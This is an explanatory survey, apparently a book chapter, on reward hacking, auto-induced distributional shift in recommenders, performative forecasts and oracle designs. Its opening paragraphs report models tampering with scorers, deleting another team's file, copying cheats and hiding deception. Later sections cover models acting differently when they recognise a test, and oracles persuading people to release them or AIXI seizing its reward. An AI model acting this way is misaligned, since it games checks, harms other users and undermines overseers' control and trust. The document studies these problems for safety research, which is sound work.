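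The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. According to Faisal, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, followed by Grok 4.7 with 50.9%. The estimates are rough. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

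These rates cover more than tampering with the scorer. Faisal explains that Gray Swan also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was using. This freed up space, so the agent had no need to touch the scorer. The 62.8% is therefore an upper limit on how often Gemini 3.8 Flash tampered with a scorer in these scenarios, and the true figure could be much lower. The gap between models is still informative because they all faced the same scenarios.

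Some benchmarks measure tampering with the evaluator separately from other kinds of cheating. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark for machine learning work that tracks changes to the evaluator and access to off-limits data as separate behaviours. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), agents can hard-code answers to programming tests or edit the test files, and the benchmark checks for edits directly. A language model judge was good at detecting unambiguous cases of cheating, and adding hidden tests improved detection very little.

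Agents can also learn cheats from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A grader that accepts one bad solution can therefore lead other agents to cheat if they can see the result.

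Some evidence suggests that training itself teaches models to favour the grader. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 beliefs about what its users wanted and what its grading program preferred. When the two conflicted, o3 favoured the grader, and more strongly as training progressed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found a much weaker effect in open models, which learned to exploit their graders very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The incentive was present in that training too, but training can reinforce an exploit only if the model first finds it.

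A model that learns to exploit its graders can also start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack sharply increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that it was allowed to exploit the grader worked better, perhaps because the model was then following instructions when it did so. Rogero notes that this method has gaps and that its success is poorly understood. The method also leaves the model able to exploit its tests, so it changes what the model learns from doing so but doesn't remove the incentive.

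## A recommender and the users who supply its data

A system that makes predictions depends on what it predicts as well as on its grader. A news service's article recommender, for example, depends on the people who visit. Suppose the service scores the recommender on how often it correctly predicts which article a visitor will click. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better, but also by changing who visits, because some people are easier to predict than others.

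For example, the recommender might predict clicks correctly 90% of the time for the half of visitors who follow a single sport and 60% of the time for the half who read about everything, giving an overall accuracy of 75%. If the second half stops using the service, accuracy rises to 90%, although the recommender has not improved at predicting anyone's clicks. A score that counted visits would fall by half.

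Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this kind of change auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. It occurs when a learning system's outputs change its own input data. The outputs can change the mix of users, as in the example, or what the same users like to click. The shift isn't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to change its own data, and does so whenever a driver brakes in time.

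Over two days, the recommender's decision has these effects:

today's recommendations → today's accuracy

today's recommendations → tomorrow's users → tomorrow's accuracy

As with an opponent that learns between games, a score that counts only today's result gives the recommender no incentive to control tomorrow's users. But training it on one click at a time may still create that incentive if the training procedure as a whole favours recommenders that do well tomorrow, even though each training step counts only today's result.

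### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if the learner would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

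The news service's recommender has an incentive to drive some users away because others are easier to predict. Training on single clicks may hide this incentive, since such training never connects a recommendation with the people who visit later. A different training method may reveal it, but the recommender may still not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away.

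"Performance" here covers the whole run, so an incentive can exist even if the diagram of a learner trained on single steps has no path. As in Carey's Q-learning example, whether there is a path depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If the agent includes the process that determines which learners survive, the path may reappear.

When a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, its training may have hidden the incentive, or the learner may be too weak to pursue it. To distinguish these cases, Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that they would expect a learner to pursue any incentive its training revealed.

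They used these to compare ordinary training with population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After a set number of ordinary training steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The ordinary steps are the inner loop, and the selection between learners is the outer loop.

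### A forecast that makes the next one easier

In the first test, the learner forecasts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the most accurate forecast of each is 0. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous forecast of the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly 0.

The learner's loss is its squared error. If it forecasts a for the second number, its average loss on that number is 1 + a², so a forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the loss compared with a forecast of 0. But it also removes an average loss of σ² on the next step. If σ² is 1, a learner that always forecasts slightly above 0.5 has a total loss of about 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for a learner that always forecasts 0. The first learner has the lower loss because it has made its data easier to predict,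 even though its forecast of the second number is worse.

Ordinary gradient descent passed this test because each training step reduces the error on the current numbers, which pushes the second forecast toward 0. Population-based training with many learners often failed, producing forecasts that were less accurate now but made the later target easier to predict.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

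In the second test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma in which its opponent's move is its own move from the previous round. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 1/2 more in the current round, whatever it did in the previous one, but cooperating adds 1 to its reward in the next round. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −1/2. By the horizon rule used earlier for learning opponents, cooperating gives the higher total once the score includes at least one later round.

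Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the inner loop gives later rewards no weight. An agent trained this way should defect. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means the training has favoured an action for its effect on the future.

Without an outer loop, the agents almost always defected. Under population-based training they often cooperated, especially with large populations and short intervals between rounds of selection. A large population is more likely to include a few unusually cooperative learners, and short intervals create more chances for them to be copied. Both cases used the same reward function and a discount factor of zero.

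### How selection favours cooperation

One reason is that the outer loop can work over a longer period than the inner loop. Suppose selection happens every ten rounds. By the tenth round, a learner that has always cooperated is earning 0, while one that has always defected is earning −1/2. Selection copies the cooperator, even though no training step gave it credit for its effect on later rounds.

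To isolate this mechanism, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based selection with an outer loop that used a standard reinforcement learning method to raise the total reward over each interval. The agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one round.

Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one round, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. The other mechanism is a correlation between present and past actions. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, and is collecting the reward for it. If it cooperates with probability p in every round, its average reward is

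$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p-1)$$

which rises with p. Comparing agents on a single round therefore favours the more cooperative ones, as long as their policies have been stable for a while.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 1/2, and selection copies its policy to a second agent. In the next round, the original defector earns −1/2 because it defected in the previous round, while the new defector earns 1/2 because it had cooperated. Selection then replaces the first defector's policy with the second's, but the two are identical. From then on both earn −1/2, less than the cooperators, and selection starts replacing them. Under the same rules, all five are cooperating again after the fifth round. This explains how cooperation can last once most agents cooperate, but not how it begins.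 The agents start with random policies, so some cooperate often from the outset.

The same correlation can mislead Q-learning even without an outer loop. A Q-learning agent keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action. If both previous moves were equally common, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But if the agent usually cooperates, an occasional defection after cooperating earns 1/2, which may raise the average for defecting enough to make the agent switch. Its next defections earn −1/2 each, so the average falls and the agent goes back to cooperating.

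In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues plotted, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Of 30 runs, 10 ended this way, and the pattern persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. However, the researchers had given each agent an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the agents always learned to defect. The Q-learning result therefore shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how often Q-learning would go wrong in practice.

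### The simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation picks a user, with loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender, a small neural network, chooses the top article, and the user clicks an article according to their interests. That type of user then becomes more or less loyal, depending on how much the top article interested them. Their interest in the top article's topic always rises.

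The experiment used 20 learners, each with its own copy of the service, and ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. The inner loop trained each network to predict clicks. The outer loop ranked the learners by accuracy every ten steps and copied the best, without changing any settings.

With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests changed faster, and the interests also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the entire audience.

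A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them articles they like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared the amount of change at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, but with less at low accuracy. They interpret this to mean that only strong learners can take advantage of the revealed incentive.

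That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in the unit tests. Learners in the selected populations reached any given accuracy sooner. Their users therefore had less time to change, which could explain the smaller shift at low accuracy. Accuracy may also rise because the audience has already narrowed to one type. Users in the simulation change under every recommender, so it can show only that selection adds to the change. The results depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on that mix changing faster than the users' interests.

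### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round. The benefit of making an environment easier to predict therefore goes to the next learner to arrive there.

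In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent now inherits another agent's previous move. If a fraction q of the agents cooperate, and cooperators and defectors inherit the same mix of moves on average, a defector earns an average of q − 1/2 and a cooperator earns q − 1. The defector earns 1/2 more whatever the value of q, so selection favours defecting. Rotation breaks the link between an agent's current action and the state it finds, so it addresses both the correlation and the longer horizon.

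In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training, except in populations of ten with an interval of one round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In every Q-learning run, swapping prevented the agents from settling into cooperation.

In the simulated news service, swapping did not significantly affect how far or how fast users changed under population-based training. Without that outer loop, swapping mainly made learning harder. In the prisoner's dilemma, every copy of the environment follows the same rules and has only two possible states, so a policy that works in one copy works in the others. The copies of the news service start with the same users, but their audiences and the users' interests diverge over time. A recommender that has learned what sports fans click may be moved to a copy where most visitors read about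 politics.

Swapping therefore requires environments that stay similar and don't affect each other, which is hard to ensure with groups of real users. Other researchers later used the same simulation to try path-specific objectives, which score an action without counting the part of its effect that runs through the users.

### Outer loops around real recommenders

Recommenders now in use have outer loops of their own. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube with two language model agents. One proposes changes to the ranking model and tests them quickly on logged data. The other picks the best candidates for trials with live users, which can take days or weeks to produce results. Both agents can consult a journal of past results, and human engineers review the metrics from the live trials. One of the changes rewrote the reward used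 in training and raised the main metric for part of the site by 0.17%.

This has the same structure as the news simulation. Inner training fits a model to immediate measures, and an outer loop selects between models using later results from people whom the models may have influenced. But YouTube's longer horizon is deliberate. Its ranking model is already trained to estimate long-term value, and the outer loop's stated goal is long-term satisfaction. Work at Pinterest also has a deliberately long horizon. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) combines several signals to train recommenders for user retention. The incentive would be hidden only if a team put such an outer loop around a model that it believed was just predicting the next click.

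An outer loop can improve a system without changing a model's weights. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that adjusts a live recommender every three days. A language model reads the measured effects of its own changes over the last three cycles and proposes the next change. In one deployment, its second round of changes overcorrected and had no measurable benefit. After several more cycles, it reached a configuration that raised the number of video-viewing sessions by 0.16%. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the agent improved only because its prompt included its earlier results. Checking only the training code would therefore not reveal this long horizon.

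Many outer loops can't reveal an incentive to change the data, because the learners can't change the data used for selection. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained groups of eight language models and replaced those that fell far behind with copies of stronger ones. On four benchmarks, this produced better models than eight independent runs with the same computing power. On one of these benchmarks, selection depended on a fixed set of 229 puzzles, and a model's answer to one puzzle didn't change the next puzzle or the set as a whole. The outer loop rewarded later performance, but the models couldn't improve that performance by changing the source of the data.

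### When the data shifts without an incentive

Even when the incentive is hidden, a model can shift its data as a side effect, and retraining on the shifted data can increase the shift.

In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) studied platforms that compete for the same users. Users sometimes go to a platform they already prefer, and otherwise pick the one that predicts best for them. Each platform trains only on the users it gets, so it becomes better for them and worse for everyone else, who then stay away. Narang and colleagues prove that if users follow their prior preferences at least half the time, a platform can end up with an arbitrarily large error over the whole population, even when a single model could serve everyone well.

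Each training step in this case only reduces the error on the current user, so shortening the horizon further would not help. Training on data from a wider source does help. In a simulation using US census records, a platform predicted employment correctly for about 60% of the whole population. When it also trained on predictions collected from competing models, this rose to about 78%, roughly one point below a model trained on everyone. In a related experiment, as few as 50 of these predictions were enough to reach about 78%.

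A population can also become easier to predict when the model never changes. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, assume that groups of users grow when they get accurate predictions and shrink when they don't. With a fixed model, average accuracy then never falls, and in the long run only the group that the model predicts best remains. This happened to the sports fans and general readers at the start of this section. Retraining the best possible model on each new population doesn't prevent it, because every stable outcome still has just one group. A mixture of groups can be in balance, but a small disturbance upsets it.

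Saig and Rosenfeld found that imperfect training can sometimes keep several groups of users, for instance when the model minimizes a stand-in for its error rate. They also give a way to stabilize a chosen mixture. If the target is an even split between two groups and one has grown to 60%, the model trains as though that group were only 40%. This serves the shrinking group better and draws its members back. In a simulation with ordinary and mirror-image photographs as the two groups, the even split gave 93.5% accuracy, against 92.6% when either group had taken over. Keeping both groups can therefore be more accurate than losing the harder one, because data from each can help the model learn about the other.

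A recommender can also affect individual users and the whole population in opposite ways. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated an online shop that regularly retrained its recommender on purchases. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, while total demand became concentrated on fewer of them.

There is a more reassuring result from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, for cases where some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. A high prediction moves the video up the page, so people watch more of it. If f* is the video's underlying quality and f_t is the prediction in round t, retraining gives

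$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

where α is the weight of quality, β is the weight of the platform's own prediction, and δ is a penalty on large predictions.

Suppose watch time depends 10% on a video's quality (α = 0.1) and 90% on the platform's prediction (β = 0.9), with no penalty. A video whose quality is worth 5 minutes starts with a prediction of 15 minutes. People watch it for 0.5 + 13.5 = 14 minutes, so the next prediction is 14. The error shrinks by a tenth each round, and less than half is left after seven rounds. If β were 1.2, the error would grow. Adding a penalty of δ = 0.5 would make predictions settle at a third of the true quality, with the gap to that value shrinking by a fifth each round. The predictions would be too low but would still rank the videos correctly. The ranking can go wrong if the platform's influence is stronger for some videos than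 for others.

The result holds only if quality stays fixed whatever the platform does. But in the simulated news service, every recommendation changed what users wanted, so they had no fixed interests for retraining to recover.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on their own output. If 10% of each round's training text is newly written by people and the latest model generates the rest, the gap between the model and human text also shrinks by a tenth per round. If developers instead keep all the old text and add new text in the same proportions, the gap shrinks much more slowly. After many rounds, halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These figures assume that each model fits its training data perfectly. Hardt notes that in practice, repeated training on generated text can make a model lose some of the variety of human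 writing.

In a live system, it is hard to tell how much of a shift the model has caused. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) note that the world also drifts for unrelated reasons, and they analyse retraining under both kinds of change. Short tests can also mislead. *RL-IF* (2026) traces how one piece of experience in reinforcement learning affects both the next update and the data that the updated system then collects. In a simulated Moon landing, two samples that looked harmful in the short run helped in the long run.

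A news service could measure its own influence by showing a random group of users a fixed selection of articles and comparing them with other users over several months. This would separate the recommender's effect from outside events, but only for people who already use the service. That limit matters because, in the worst case that Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues consider in *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), the people in the sample come to fit the model's predictions while the wider population moves away from those predictions, so the model looks most accurate on the people it has changed.

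## A forecaster whose forecasts change what happens

A recommender can change the data it will meet tomorrow. A published forecast can change the very event that determines the forecaster's score. Suppose an AI system forecasts whether a planned music festival will go ahead, and its score depends only on accuracy. Sponsors read the forecast before deciding whether to commit. The diagram has two chains:

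forecast → score

forecast → sponsors' decisions → festival → score

The longer chain lets the system raise its score by making the festival easier to predict. Shortening the episode doesn't remove this chain, because nobody can score the forecast until the festival has happened or been cancelled.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. In one of its examples, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

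A predictor can influence people even if it has no skill. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people repeated a choice task over five rounds and saw an AI's prediction of their choice each time. The AI's way of predicting never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted to it.

### Why the honest forecast scores worst

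Suppose that publishing a forecast of p gives the festival a probability of 0.1 + 0.8p of going ahead. The score is the squared error, so lower is better: (1 − p)² if the festival goes ahead and p² if it doesn't. The expected error is

$$(0.1+0.8p)(1-p)^2 + (0.9-0.8p)\,p^2 = 0.1 + 0.6p - 0.6p^2$$

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct once people have read it. Here that requires p = 0.1 + 0.8p, and the only solution is 0.5. This honest forecast has the largest expected error, 0.25. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the smallest, 0.1, although publishing them makes the true chances 0.1 and 0.9.

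*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses a standard formula that explains this. If p is the forecast probability and q is the event's true probability after publication, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is.

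| Forecast | True chance once published | Error from a wrong forecast | Error from uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.224 | 0.226 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

Normally a forecaster can't change how uncertain the outcome is, so it does best by forecasting honestly. Here, a wrong forecast can remove 0.16 of uncertainty while adding only 0.01 of error.

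A forecaster scored on accuracy has no built-in preference for any particular outcome, and in the festival example it is indifferent between a festival and no festival. But it does favour predictable outcomes, and a small asymmetry can turn that into a preference for a bad one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, which influences whether readers withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent, meaning that publishing them makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. However, when expected squared error is calculated from the paper's formula, the best forecast is 1, which causes a run with probability 0.946 and has an expected error of 0.054. The best low forecast, about 0.03, has an expected error of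 0.078, so a forecaster scored only on accuracy would choose the forecast that makes a run likely.

When a forecast has less influence on the outcome, the distortion is usually smaller. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, the honest forecast is 0.75. The forecast with the lowest expected error is about 0.83, which makes the true chance about 0.77.

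### What retraining does

Training doesn't always lead to the forecast with the best score. Suppose the festival forecaster starts at 0.9 and, after each batch of similar festivals, changes its forecast to the share that went ahead. Its next forecasts are 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705, and later ones approach 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower expected loss when each is judged on the data it produces. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data depend weakly enough on the model. For squared error, the event's probability must change by less than the forecast does. The festival meets this condition because its probability changes by 0.8 times the change in the forecast.

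They also prove a limit on the distance between stable and optimal models, and the limit shrinks as the influence weakens. For the festival the limit is 0.8, which rules out little because forecasts only run from 0 to 1. Here, retraining leads to the forecast with the highest expected error.

The two solutions differ because retraining treats the outcomes as fixed. Suppose the current forecast is 0.6, which makes the true chance 0.58. An ordinary training step compares the forecast with the outcomes and lowers it slightly. A method that accounted for the forecast's influence would raise it, because the expected error keeps falling as the forecast rises from 0.5 to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures that hold the outcomes fixed lead to self-consistent forecasts, or close to them. If there is more than one such forecast, the starting point can determine which one the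 system reaches.

This means that some training methods hide the incentive and others reveal it, as with the recommender. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even if no training step rewards it for doing so. These include population-based training and the model itself searching for the forecast with the best expected score.

### Looking for a better scoring rule

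A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster whose forecasts have no influence gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both strictly proper. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether any such rule would still reward honesty when forecasts do have influence. They assume that the forecaster knows how its forecast affects the event and chooses the forecast with the best expected score, but that the person who sets the rule doesn't know the effect.

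They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some case, even when the event responds so weakly to the forecast that only one forecast is self-consistent. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* discusses this result and concludes that no rule can reward honesty in every case, because a rule must be strictly proper to reward honesty when forecasts have no influence.

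If a forecast's influence on the outcome is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, a best-scoring forecast that avoids the extremes is almost never self-consistent. But for a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 0.5. In the coin example, the gap equals this limit, which is 0.2 × 0.33, or about 0.07.

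For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a rule that makes the gap as small as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this guarantee must make some errors matter far more than others. In their example, a human expert earns millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 but only a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

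Boeken and colleagues propose to score only the first part of the squared error, (p − q)². A forecast of 0.5 for the festival would then have an expected penalty of 0, and forecasts of 0 and 1 would each have 0.01. The person scoring doesn't know q, but can estimate the penalty without bias from n outcomes that followed the same forecast:

$$(\hat p - p)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the outcomes in which the event happened. This needs at least two outcomes, so it could work for a forecast about many similar patients but not for a single festival.

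Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. If a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing, and a forecast of few cases doesn't, either forecast may turn out wrong because of how people respond to it. A forecaster can still correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it, as long as the forecast affects cases only through the decision to distance.

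But the forecaster may then gain by influencing the decision. Suppose the festival's organiser will choose the venue with the higher forecast chance of selling out. The true chances are 50% for a park and 25% for a hall. If the forecaster reports these honestly, she chooses the park, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If it instead reports 20% for the park, she chooses the hall, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected error falls to about 0.19.

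Hudson shows that competition can remove this incentive. Two forecasters each receive their own score minus the other's, and the organiser believes the more optimistic forecast for each venue. If one falsely reports 20% for the park and the other truthfully reports 50%, she chooses the park and the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.09. If both report 20%, either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth. Neither gains by steering her to a venue that is easier to forecast, because that improves both scores equally. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true chances. In a toy experiment, training with this competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than just removing the incentive to manipulate.

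### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Researchers call an AI system that can only answer questions an oracle. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the oracle is extremely intelligent and that at least one answer it could give would persuade people to release it and give it the highest possible reward. The paper proposes two designs meant to be safe even in this worst case.

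Their counterfactual oracle earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle answers, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. In all other episodes, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down before people read what it wrote. If E is the hiding event and $I_E$ is 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise, the reward for an answer o about a quantity F is

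$$R = I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where S is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is the expected value of F given E. The answer can't affect that value, because when E happens nobody has read it.

If the festival has a 0.3 chance of going ahead when nobody reads a forecast, a forecast of p has an expected squared error of (p − 0.3)² + 0.21 in a scored episode, so the oracle's best forecast is 0.3. It gains nothing by forecasting 0 or 1, or by writing something that would persuade its users to release it.

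The oracle can't influence its score through the festival, because the forecast affects the festival only when people read it, and the festival affects the score only when they don't. A diagram with a single node for the festival would still show a path from the forecast through the festival to the score. A twin diagram, which *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) mentions as an earlier way of modelling this design, shows the festival twice, with the forecast leading to the festival in the world where people read it and the score depending on the festival in the world where they don't.

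The design scores only the answers it hides. If it hides 1% of them, 10,000 questions yield only 100 scores, and users get no answer to those 100 questions. Hiding more answers gives more training data but makes the oracle less useful. Somebody also has to make sure the hidden answers can be scored. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, people have to be willing to test the treatment without seeing the oracle's answer. They also mustn't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict what happens after they read the second one's answer.

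The other drawback is that the answers predict what would happen if no one saw them. When the organisers publish the forecast of 0.3, the festival's chance rises to 0.34. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its forecasts, but not when people did.

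This is an advantage for warnings, because someone who asks about future risks wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, and hopes that people will then act to prevent it. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also avoids the shortage of scored episodes, because it hides answers only inside the world model the oracle uses for planning. The answers then depend on how good that model is.

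Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to forecasting a world where nobody reads the oracle's answer, since the people who asked will read it. He would have the oracle predict what happens after people read its answer, but report a range instead of a single number. The festival's range starts at 0.3, its chance with no forecast. Publishing 0.3 would raise the chance to 0.34, publishing 0.34 would raise it to 0.372, and so on towards 0.5. The oracle therefore reports 0.3 to 0.5. Whatever number in this range the sponsors settle on, the resulting chance is also in the range.

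This result requires that a higher forecast never lowers the event's chance, and that a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the numbers within it would. A fixed rule determines the range, so the oracle can't pick whichever self-consistent forecast suits it. But a range is less precise than a single number, and computing it requires estimating how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published.

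### Limiting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no". People always read the answer, so every episode can be scored. The list contains no message that would persuade anyone to release the oracle.

Even with the list, the oracle can make its own answer come true. Suppose it may answer only "yes" or "no" about the festival, and sponsors treat these as forecasts of 1 and 0. If the sponsors saw no answer, "no" would be correct 70% of the time. Once they see an answer and react to it, that answer is correct 90% of the time, whichever it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

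Several harmless answers may also combine into a dangerous message. Suppose the designers consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes 10 bits. They could get 5 bits from each of two oracles. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can score only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both oracles released.

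### Episodes that earn no score

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that their oracle maximizes reward, so it ignores unscored episodes. A trained system might instead have learned to make forecasts that come true, whether or not anyone scores them.

Suppose 1% of the festival forecasts are hidden and the system tries to minimize its error over all episodes. A forecast of 0 has an average error of about 0.10, compared with 0.23 for a forecast of 0.3. But if the system can't tell which forecasts will be hidden, it has to forecast 0 in the scored episodes too. Its expected error there is 0.30, while a forecast of 0.3 would give 0.21, so training pushes it back towards 0.3.

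This correction stops working if the system can recognise scored episodes, because it can then forecast 0.3 in those and 0 in the rest. That is a realistic concern, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less in one environment when a line in the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark. The correction is also weak for rare questions, because with 1% of answers hidden, a type of question that comes up 50 times has a 60% chance of never being scored.

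Training only on past events has a similar weakness. The forecaster can't influence those events, so it never gains by manipulation during training, but Hudson warns that it may behave differently once it is in use and knows that its forecasts have effects. Random hiding at least tests the system on current questions whose answers people might read.

Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero is working on a forecaster that never trains on the effects of its own published answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training it on a fixed set of data and forbidding developers to choose between versions by how well their forecasts turn out after release. The forecaster could still predict what would follow from publishing a given answer. Separate code would decide what to publish, using written criteria that people can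 inspect. If several different forecasts would each be accurate once published, the code could choose the one with the least predicted harm, such as a 0.1 chance of a bank run instead of 0.9.

Bengio and colleagues accept that such a forecaster might still develop goals of its own, and they prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous one. The limit is the largest share of dangerous forecasters at any level of training loss, before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. For example, if the share were one in a million and training could raise it a hundredfold, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that both quantities should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward such errors, but they haven't measured either quantity for a real system.

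Their rule applies to one training run at a time. Developers may add the effects of published forecasts to the data for a later run, so one forecaster's answers can still affect what the next one learns. If the later run only fits the data, it is ordinary retraining, which led the festival forecaster to 0.5. If developers also kept whichever forecasters had the lowest error after release, they would favour those that forecast 0 or 1.

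## A sealed room in which reward ends with the episode

The festival forecast could affect its own score because sponsors read it before anyone could score it. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) reverse this order with Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent whose answers can reach the outside world only after the reward for them is final. They extended the design in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

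BoMAI is a variant of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for a general reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer could simulate, so it would probably come to believe that its reward depends on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. If it could seize those keys and keep everyone else away, it would, because that would give it the highest reward for the rest of its life. Cohen and colleagues wanted an equally general agent that was "unambitious", meaning that it had no incentive to seek power over the outside world.

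### The room and the door

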